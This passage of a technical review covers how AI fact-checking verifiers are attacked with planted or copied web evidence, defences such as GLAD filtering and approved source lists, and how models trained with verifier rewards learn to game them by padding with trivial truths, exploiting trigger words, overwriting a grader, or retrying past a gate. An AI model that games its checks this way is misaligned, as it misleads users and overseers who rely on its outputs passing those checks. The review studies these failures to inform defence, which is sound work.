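Exact accuracy does not distinguish a reversed verdict from a less certain one. With one altered document, RAFTS on GPT-5.4 fell from 52% of labels correct to 9%, but its partial-credit score fell only from 83% to 61%. This suggests that it often moved to the middle of the scale instead of reversing its verdict. A gate that releases only claims rated true would then withhold many true claims without necessarily releasing more false ones. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the verifiers rated false claims as true, so the gate's false acceptance rate cannot be calculated from their results.

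The benchmark may also be easier than real use. Wang and colleagues collected some of the claims from fact-checking sites, and their search tools could query one of those sites, so the clean evidence may sometimes include a published verdict. In real use, an attacker can pick a claim too new or obscure to have one.

### Filtering out what does not fit

Qazi and colleagues tested whether software could remove planted sentences before the verifier used them. They used two standard collections of claims and web reports. RAWFC has 1,612 training claims with three possible labels and about 248,000 sentences of evidence. LIAR-RAW has 10,065 training claims with six possible labels and about 627,000 sentences. They added five misleading sentences for each training claim, which made up 3.1% of the sentences in RAWFC and 7.4% in LIAR-RAW.

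Their verifier was DeBERTa, a small language model trained on examples to label claims. The planted sentences appeared only in its training evidence, not in the test evidence. The experiment therefore measures the lasting damage that contaminated training evidence does to a verifier. It does not show what happens when a sound verifier is given a planted page, which is closer to what GPE tests.

On LIAR-RAW, the verifier's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, roughly halved, from about 0.27 to 0.14 on average over five training runs. Qazi and colleagues report a similar drop, 46.9%, as the largest in their initial single-run tests. On RAWFC, F1 fell less, from 0.556 to 0.519 with one search model, Nomic, and from 0.574 to 0.533 with the other, Qwen. Both RAWFC drops are about as large as the ordinary variation between training runs.

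The researchers' own filter, GLAD, starts with 20 retrieved sentences and discards the ten most suspicious. One sign of suspicion is a low average similarity to the other retrieved sentences:

$$\text{coh}(e_i) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j)$$

where **v**ᵢ is the list of numbers for sentence *i* and *k* is 20. The other sign is unusual vocabulary. The next table gives the share of the lost F1 that each defence recovered. Negative values mean that the defence made matters worse.

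| Defence | RAWFC, Nomic | RAWFC, Qwen | LIAR-RAW, Nomic | LIAR-RAW, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | 71% | 73% | 47% | 70% |
| RAGDefender | −34% | 0% | 8% | 3% |
| Similarity alone | 80% | 43% | 45% | 54% |
| Vocabulary alone | −8% | −116% | 14% | 4% |
| GLAD (both signs) | 139% | 72% | 73% | 80% |

The RAWFC columns are not very informative because they divide by a loss that is hardly distinguishable from noise, which is also how a recovery of 139% can arise. On LIAR-RAW, GLAD recovered roughly three quarters of the loss, and it barely reduced performance when the researchers ran it on clean evidence.

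GLAD removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences it saw, though discarding ten of the 20 sentences at random would remove about half. RAGDefender removed only 27% to 38%, fewer than a random choice would. Its designers had reported 94% accuracy, but against a different type of attack that produces less natural text. Qazi and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Fanzhen Liu and colleagues that catalogued 53 attacks on automated fact-checking and found matching defences for fewer than a quarter.

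GLAD also depends on most of the retrieved sentences being genuine and similar to one another. In a data void, the planted pages may be the majority, and the one genuine page would then look like the outlier. The attackers in this test did not know about the filter. An attacker who did could write text that more closely resembles the genuine sentences, and Qazi and colleagues consider testing against such attackers the most urgent next step.

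### Five pages and one witness

The usual advice to require several agreeing sources can fail when the sources all repeat the same unchecked claim. Suppose a checker has to verify that a town's tap water failed a safety test in March. A resident makes the claim on a blog. A local news site reports it with a link to the blog, two other sites republish the news story, and an AI-written digest rewords it without naming a source. A rule that requires three agreeing sources would accept the claim, even if nobody had checked it and all five pages relied on the resident's word alone.

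A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an independent source would make the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. One such source multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Five independent sources multiply them by 4⁵ = 1,024, while five copies of one source multiply them by only 4. If there is a probability *d* that all five have the same origin, and they are otherwise independent, the factor is

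$$\frac{0.8\,d + 0.8^5(1-d)}{0.2\,d + 0.2^5(1-d)}$$

If the claim was as likely to be true as false before the search, the results are:

| Chance that all five pages copy one origin | Factor | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 143 | 99.3% |
| 10% | 18 | 94.9% |
| 100% | 4 | 80.0% |

Even a 1% chance of copying removes most of the apparent strength of the evidence. Adding more pages hardly helps, because a false claim with many supporting pages is much more likely to have spread by copying than through separate mistakes. A planted page should not change the odds at all, because the attacker would publish it whether the claim is true or false.

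Two blog posts and two preprints about bixonimania, and the papers that cited them, all trace back to one team. When several Pravda sites republish the same item, those copies also share a single origin. Copies can also start from an AI system's error, as happened with the withdrawn court opinions.

Software can easily detect verbatim copies and can sometimes follow links back to an origin. Reworded copies are harder to spot, and a language model can produce them at almost no cost. When Wang and colleagues gathered evidence for GPE, they told the search model to "avoid same-origin retellings", merged pages with the same address, and grouped pages by publisher. They did not measure how well these steps worked. Grouping by publisher might not reveal that sites with different names draw on the same material.

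Asking how each source could know is more useful. For the tap water, the laboratory's report and a statement from the water company would count as two sources even if no other page mentioned the test, while a thousand reposts of the blog would add nothing. A checker can trace the claim back to the earliest page and count only sources that had their own access to the facts. When the claim can't be traced further, as with the digest, it is safer to treat the page as a copy.

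The checker also has to distinguish a page that supports a claim from one that merely repeats it. Germain's BBC article included the hot dog ranking to explain that it was false. A verifier that counted mentions would have treated this article from a respected broadcaster as a second source for the ranking.

### Approved sources

A checker can instead search only sources that its operator has approved, such as news agencies, health authorities and reference works. An attacker then has to get a falsehood past an editor, and neither Germain's website nor a Pravda page would appear in the results. Qazi and colleagues chose collections of web reports for their tests partly because edited encyclopaedias have controls that make it harder to plant falsehoods. But Qazi and colleagues also cite Carlini and colleagues (2024), who showed that someone could insert malicious content into widely used datasets,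 including stored copies of Wikipedia, for less than $60.

Approval of a source should depend on who checks its content, because some respected sites publish material that they have not reviewed. An operator might reasonably put a preprint server on a list of scholarly sources, and the bixonimania papers would then pass as approved evidence. Reader comments and sponsored articles would pass in the same way if the operator approved the whole of a news site.

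The main drawback of checking only against a list of mainstream outlets is reduced coverage. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited Pravda sites on narrow subjects that mainstream outlets had not covered. A search limited to the list would return nothing on those subjects. This is safe if the gate then abstains, but a gate that makes the closed-world assumption would reject true claims about small towns, minor companies and recent events.

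Whether an approved list is worth using depends on how often people plant pages. Suppose there are 1,000 true claims and 50 false ones supported by planted pages. A checker that searches the whole web releases 900 of the true claims and 20 of the false ones, while a checker with an approved list releases 600 and one. These figures are made up, but the trade-off is realistic. The list prevents 19 false releases and withholds 300 more true claims, so it is worth using if a false release does more harm than withholding about 16 true claims. That is plausible for medical advice and much less so for film trivia. If only five of the false claims had planted support, the list would prevent about two false releases while still withholding 300 more true claims, so each false release would have to do roughly ten times more harm to justify using the list.

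An operator can reduce this drawback by searching the approved sources first and using the open web only when they have nothing relevant. The gate could then release claims supported only by the open web with a label that names the source, or send them to a person. It should not treat them as confirmed, because an attacker would pick claims that the approved sources do not cover. Someone also has to choose the approved sources, and Evans and colleagues' worry that bodies that judge truth could be captured applies to that choice.

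### Abstaining when the evidence conflicts

Yang's checker can answer "uncertain". Yang compared it with three versions of the same model, GPT-5.4, that had to give a true or false verdict on each of 95 claims. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 92 | 3 | 0 |
| Model asked to reason step by step | 92 | 3 | 0 |
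| Model with web search | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Yang's checker | 87 | 2 | 6 |

Yang emphasises that the checker, which could abstain, was right on 97.8% of the claims it answered. But the version that searched the web and always answered made the same number of mistakes and gave six more correct verdicts, so abstaining did not reduce the number of errors on this test.

The test was poorly suited to showing the value of abstention because the model got 92 answers right without search, leaving few errors to prevent. In five of the six abstentions, the evidence came from web pages, news or forums, which Yang takes as a sign of caution about weak sources. But most of the other claims relied on the same kind of source, so the pattern may mean little. The test included no planted evidence.

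Abstention should help more when a planted page contradicts genuine ones, since the verifier can detect the conflict without knowing which side is right. But an attacker can also use abstention to block a true claim, such as a safety warning about a product. A few pages that dispute the warning may be enough to make the gate abstain, even if they don't lead the verifier to label the warning false. The result for RAFTS suggests that one altered document in three can sometimes have this effect. The gate should therefore check where a conflict comes from and abstain only when credible, independent sources disagree.

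A checker that abstains only when sources conflict also misses attacks on subjects that nobody else has covered. When Germain published his ranking, no page disputed it, so such a checker would not have abstained. It needs a second condition, such as support from at least one source with independent knowledge of the facts. Germain's page might pass even that test, because it claimed to report the results of a contest. The checker would have to look for evidence of the contest itself, such as an organiser, a venue or another competitor's account, and abstain if it found none.

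## Database checks used as a training reward

People planted the hot dog ranking and the bixonimania papers for AI systems to find. A model can also learn to get bad answers past a check without outside help if developers use the check as a reward in *reinforcement learning*. In this training, the model writes several answers to each question, the verifier scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. After thousands of questions, the model tends to write whatever scores well.

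Models learn to game checks that look facts up. In the experiments closest to a database lookup, they mostly did so by making true statements that were of little use to the person asking. The clearest cases of models learning to get wrong answers accepted come from other automatic checks, such as test programs and AI judges.

### Factual precision

The usual score for a long text is its *factual precision*, the share of its atomic claims that the verifier finds supported:

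$$P = \frac{F}{T}$$

where *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* the number of all claims. Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 to compute this for AI-written biographies. A language model splits the biography into claims, sentence by sentence, and a model then checks each claim against passages from Wikipedia. SAFE, from 2024, splits texts in much the same way but uses web search results instead of Wikipedia, and can run several searches for one claim. VeriScore, from the same year, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and checks them with Google Search.

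These scores don't measure whether the claims are worth making. If six of a biography's ten claims are true, its precision is 60%. Adding ten sentences such as "She is a person" and "She was born" would teach the reader nothing more but raise the precision to 16/20, or 80%.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how far this can go. They wrote a few examples of biographies full of trivial or repeated claims and fine-tuned two models to write in that style. They also built a filter, Core, that removes such claims before scoring. On biographies, FActScore gave these results:

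| Text | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 is a much weaker model than Mistral, but it scored far higher by writing trivial statements than Mistral did without gaming the check. Repeating a fact did not work for GPT-2, probably because a model must first produce at least one correct fact about the person.

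Core gives each claim a weight of −log *P*(claim | trivial facts), where the trivial facts are statements such as "this person exists". A claim that is certain given these facts has a weight of zero, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a weight of about 6.9. Core then picks the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim follows from another. This removes paraphrases, and the scorer checks only the remaining claims.

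Jiang and colleagues deliberately trained their models to exploit the score, so their results prove that the weakness exists, but not that a model would find it in ordinary training.

### Rewards for precision, detail and relevance

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a study from Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with VeriScore as the reward. They did not teach the model any trick for scoring well. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes to check an answer, which is too slow for training, so they ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

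A reward for precision alone can reportedly lead a model to write much shorter and less detailed answers. An answer with a single correct fact scores as well as one with fifty correct facts and no errors, so a model can raise its precision by giving only the few facts it is surest of.

Rewarding the number of supported claims as well, an obvious remedy, invites padding. In an early experiment, the researchers asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model answered that Wildes is an immigration attorney and said that details of his work were not readily available. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law, so the answer was precise and detailed even though almost none of it was about Wildes.

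Their full reward for an answer *y* to a question *x* therefore has three parts:

$$R(y \mid x) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[y \succ y_{\text{ref}}]$$

The first term is the precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer with no claims does not cause division by zero. The second rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each further claim worth less than the one before. The third is μ if a language model judges the answer better than one from a reference model, and zero otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 whatever it contains.

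Whether a model can raise its reward by padding depends on λ, the weight on supported claims, and μ, the weight on the comparison with the reference answer. With both at 0.1, losing the comparison lowers the reward by 0.1, but tripling the number of supported claims raises it by about 0.1 × ln 3 = 0.11, so the model can come out slightly ahead. With λ at 0.01, it would need about 22,000 times as many claims to make up the same loss.

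Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained versions with different weights. Averaged over six sets of test questions, the results were:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
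| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The judge rated the version with the highest precision lowest. That version had learned to pad its answers with general, true statements that had little to do with the question. The padding returned with all three terms and the larger λ, as expected from the arithmetic above.

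The table does not show the loss of detail that the researchers warn about, since rewarding precision alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30. The 1 in the denominator may have helped. With it, one true claim scores 1/2, ten score 10/11 and fifty score 50/51, so the precision term slightly rewards length.

The researchers chose the version with precision and relevance as their main model, so their headline results come from a reward with the detail term switched off. Its precision improved on all six test sets:

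| Test set | Precision before | Precision after | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% | 79.4% | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% | 70.3% | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% | 79.7% | 50.4% |
| Biography | 25.9% | 47.1% | 59.8% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2% | 54.8% | 47.1% |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% | 77.1% | 52.8% |

These gains are large, but Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used VeriScore both as the reward and to measure the final results. They ran it with different models in the two roles, which rules out some kinds of overfitting. A weakness in VeriScore itself would still raise both scores, and no people checked the answers. On Factory-Hard, precision more than doubled, but the judge slightly preferred the original model's answers.

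### All-or-nothing rewards

Padding an answer raises its score when the reward gives partial credit. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) removes partial credit. Its verifier, a language model, compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

Suppose each claim in an answer is true with probability 0.95, independently of the others. An answer with ten such claims earns the reward 60% of the time, and one with thirty earns it only 21% of the time. Adding trivial claims doesn't increase the reward, and a single false claim can lose all of it, so the model does better to leave out whatever it is unsure of. It does better still to answer "I don't know", which contradicts no page and earns the full reward.

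To prevent this, the training also penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. When the researchers made the penalty too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers. They also stopped training if a version lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, so the stable scores below partly reflect that rule. For Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the results were:

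| Measure | Before | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval (an AI judge's preference) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

The two rewards reduced false claims in long answers by similar amounts but differed mainly in their effect on quality. The model trained on VeriScore lost more than a fifth of its AlpacaEval score. It had learned to write vague, high-level text that was easy to confirm. In biographies, the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward made an average of 13.6 claims, down from 30.0, while the average number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

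On short questions, much of the improvement came from declining to answer. The model abstained on 55% of the questions in PopQA, which covers lesser-known people and things, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. When the researchers told it to guess anyway, it was as accurate as before training, so the training had not erased any of its knowledge.

The all-or-nothing reward penalises only claims that the retrieved pages contradict, so a false claim that none of them mentions goes unpenalised. A model could in principle learn to invent details too obscure for any page to contradict. The trained model apparently did not do this on a large scale, because the final tests counted unsupported claims as wrong and their share fell.

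A later comparison found almost no difference between the two rewards. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained four models with each and scored them on five sets of questions:

| Model | Before | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

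Llama gained more than six points from either reward, and the two smaller Qwen models gained practically nothing. This seems to conflict with the large improvements that Chen, Asai and colleagues found on the same Qwen models, but the scores measure different things. Luo and colleagues combined precision *P* with a measure of detail, *D* = min(*F*/*K*, 1), where *K* is the number of correct claims one would expect:

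$$F_1 = \frac{2PD}{P+D}$$

With *K* = 20, an answer with 15 true claims out of 30 has a precision of 0.50, a detail score of 0.75 and a combined score of 0.60. If training cuts it to 10 true claims out of 13, precision rises to 0.77, detail falls to 0.50 and the combined score is 0.61. A model can therefore become much more reliable with almost no change in the combined score if it also says less. The score also ignores relevance, so it cannot show the drop in quality that distinguished the two rewards in the earlier study.

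Luo and colleagues got better results by using the verifier to prepare training examples instead of as a reward. They had VeriScore label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, had GPT-5 rewrite the answers to rely on the reliable steps, and trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. Llama-3.1-8B reached 71.8 with this method. Because the model gets no score for its own attempts during training, it has less opportunity to learn what the verifier wrongly accepts.

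### True claims that mislead together

Consider an AI-written summary of a drug trial with 200 patients:

"In the trial, 100 patients took the drug. Of these, 80 recovered within a week."

Suppose both claims are true, and that 80 of the 100 patients who took a placebo also recovered within a week. Most readers of the summary will conclude that the drug works, though the trial doesn't support that conclusion. The summary's factual precision is 2/2, or 100%, and its all-or-nothing reward is 1, since no page contradicts either sentence. Adding the placebo result would make the precision 3/3, still 100%, and leave the all-or-nothing reward at 1, so neither reward gives the model any reason to include the result that would correct readers' impression.

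Splitting a text into claims loses what the claims imply together. Evans and colleagues proposed in 2021 to work out what a statement claims and then judge each claim separately. The first step could in principle add "the drug speeds recovery" to the list of claims, and a verifier would then find no support for it. Extraction methods mostly have a narrower aim. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the usual requirement, that each claim should make sense alone and keep the meaning it had in context, and both claims about the trial meet it.

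Evidence is lacking on how often this happens. In their review of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos and colleagues point out that a sound claim can mislead because readers infer more than it states. They also found no criterion under which splitting a claim into parts preserves its truth. They did not test their argument about readers, and the training experiments with VeriScore did not measure what readers would conclude. A judge that compares whole answers might detect the missing placebo group, but only if it already has the trial's details or looks them up.

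### Fifty tries without training

A model need not learn anything for false answers to get through. Repeated attempts at a gate are enough. Suppose a gate wrongly accepts 2% of false answers, and the system retries up to 50 times on a question it cannot answer. If the errors are independent, the chance that a false answer passes is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

The model is the same on the fiftieth attempt as on the first. If it never produces a correct draft for a question, every draft released is a false one that the gate failed to catch.

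The independence assumption matters a great deal because a verifier that misreads one answer to a question is likely to misread similar answers too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers in training, cites a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight answers to the same question. A correlation of 0 would mean the failures are unrelated, and 1 would mean they all occur together. The figure is only a rough guide to false acceptances, because most of that checker's failures were false rejections and differences in difficulty between questions may explain part of the correlation.

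To see the effect, suppose the rate of false acceptance still averages 2% but varies between questions according to a beta distribution, a standard model for rates of this kind:

| Correlation between errors on one question | Chance that a false answer passes within 50 tries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 29% |
| 0.53 | 8% |
| 1 | 2% |

Correlated errors make retries much safer on average because they concentrate the risk on a few questions where nearly every false answer passes. Anyone who looks for those questions can exploit them. Before allowing dozens of retries, an operator should measure the correlation by submitting many false answers to the same question.

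### When accepted errors spread

Gupta and Joshi's main conclusion is that, in training, the kind of error a verifier makes matters more than how often it makes one. If errors are random, a correct answer still earns more on average than a false one. The difference is *a* − *b*, where *a* is the rate at which correct answers pass and *b* is the rate at which false ones do. In theory, the speed of learning is proportional to this difference, so learning stops when it is zero and reverses when it is negative.

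One experiment flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which reduces the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when trained with correct rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

Errors that a model can trigger are far more damaging. In another experiment, the verifier accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model trained with it solved 0.6% of a set of arithmetic problems, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound verifier. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this harm, because the model did not learn to use it. Another model was trained with an AI judge that tended to approve anything that began like careful reasoning, and 94% of its outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:". *Gaia2*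 (2026) reports a similar case in which an agent learned to overwhelm an AI judge with increasingly complicated code-like text until the developers added another check.

A database lookup makes both kinds of error. A server that times out at random would mostly slow training. A squatted package name passes every time, as in the oracle poisoning that Spracklen and colleagues describe. The reviewed studies don't test lookups of this kind. Most concern mathematics or code, and 44 of the 46 that trained a model used a Qwen model.

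Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when accepted errors spread. Let *A* be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and *h* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of answers that are correct is

$$C = A(1-h)$$

Training on the database check raises the share of answers that pass (*A*) without accounting for the share of passing answers that are wrong (*h*). If *A* rises from 60% to 80% while *h* rises from 20% to 50%, the reward goes up by a third, but the share of all answers that both pass and are correct falls from 48% to 40%.

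Two things drive *h* upwards. Wrong answers that often pass at the start get a larger share of the reinforcement, so common errors tend to become more common. Training may also move the model from rejected answers towards wrong but accepted ones faster than towards correct ones. In a simulation, training made the model more accurate when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 30% were wrong, accuracy rose and then fell, and when 50% were wrong, it fell throughout.

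In another experiment, a small language model was trained to replace digits according to rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on a mixture that included correct answers and copies of the hint. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

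Nobody could have discovered this from the training records. Moya and colleagues prove that the records look the same whether every accepted answer is correct or some are wrong, because the verifier gives a wrong answer it accepts the same score as a correct one. When the researchers used the true status of a quarter of the accepted answers to correct the training, 95.2% of the final answers were correct. For a database check, an audit of this kind would have to rely on something other than the database, such as a person reading the package's code or the cited paper.

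*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven faulty verifiers with an exact one. The model had to explain why a program had allowed or blocked an action by naming which of ten facts about the situation mattered. Because the program's rules were known, software could compute the right explanation in every case. Training with the exact verifier raised the model's true score from 0.731 to 0.838 in one run and to 0.905 in another.

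One faulty verifier checked whether the named facts were enough to settle the decision, but did not penalise extra ones. The model learned to name more facts, going from about five or six to about eight. In one run, this verifier gave it a score of 0.940 while its true score fell to 0.667. Even before training, the verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher in about a fifth of the comparisons, so using it to pick the best of several drafts would also sometimes select a worse one.

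An outdated verifier did little harm. With one rule missing, the model reached 0.875 and 0.840, no worse than with the exact verifier. Training depends mainly on which answers score higher than others, and the old rules still ranked them in nearly the right order. An outdated record does more harm in a release gate, which confirms each claim that matches it. The damage from generous verifiers averaged about 0.22 in the original runs but between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten runs with other software, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain the difference.

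A stronger verifier helps, up to a point. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions, with an AI judge that marked each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models then re-marked the answers. The table gives the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected:

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
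|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no trend | 19% to 28%, no trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the medical model's apparent improvement was credit it did not deserve. Both judges made the same types of mistake in similar proportions. In 36% of the cases, the answer met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. Verifiers that decide whether a source supports a claim could easily make the same mistake by confirming a compound claim when the source supports only part of it.

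Quality declined even with the strong judge. When the three models compared whole medical answers without the list, they preferred those from before the training on 78% of the questions. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. The judge applied the list fairly well, but the fault was in the list, where about 90% of the marks were for including something and few were for avoiding errors. These AI judges applied written criteria rather than looking claims up in a database, but rewarding a model for the number of supported claims creates the same incentive to include more.

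### Useless truths, copying and deception

People use the term "gaming the check" for several behaviours, and they call for different responses:

| Behaviour | Example | Is the answer true? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting an error in the check | Recommending a squatted package because the registry lists it | No | Better verifier or reference, independent audits |
| Satisfying the check with useless truths | Describing immigration law when asked about Leon Wildes | Yes | A reward for relevance |
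| Copying from the reference | Repeating a revenue figure from the company's filing | Yes, if the filing is right | None needed at a release gate |

A better database would not have improved the answer about Wildes, because the problem was not in the database. A reward for relevance does not screen out a squatted package that fits the question perfectly.

Most operators of a release gate want the model to copy from the reference. A model that reads Apple's operating expenses from the filing gives the right figure, and users don't care whether it could have recalled it. In a test of what a model knows or can work out, however, copying is cheating. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a well-known test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems from memory and Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%, which suggests that the Qwen model had seen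 the test in training.

Memorization may explain why rewards assigned at random raised a Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 21 points, close to the 29 points from correct rewards. The gains largely disappeared on a newer test. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a developer who tests a lookup-based reward on old questions could credit the reward with improvements that came from memory. Testing on questions written after the model's training data ends avoids this problem.

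None of these behaviours requires an intention to deceive. Moya and colleagues define a hack as any wrong answer that the verifier accepts, whatever its cause. Reinforcement learning makes answers that happened to score well more likely, so a model can come to exploit a weakness in the verifier without representing it as a weakness. The Wildes answer even included a statement that it lacked details. Researchers also helped produce several of the most striking results by training models on examples of trivial biographies or putting misleading hints into the prompts.

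To deceive deliberately, a model would have to treat its answer as false and give it in order to be believed. The evidence here shows learned exploitation but does not establish deception. The closest evidence about a model's internal state comes from a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, in which Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that graded it. Researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that tracked the cheating, and when they reduced the reward for answers that showed the pattern, cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% of attempts. The model evidently had some internal trace of the shortcut, but a habit could leave such a trace as well as a plan could. A better test would establish separately that a model knows the right answer, then see whether it gives a false one only when it has reason to think the check will accept it.
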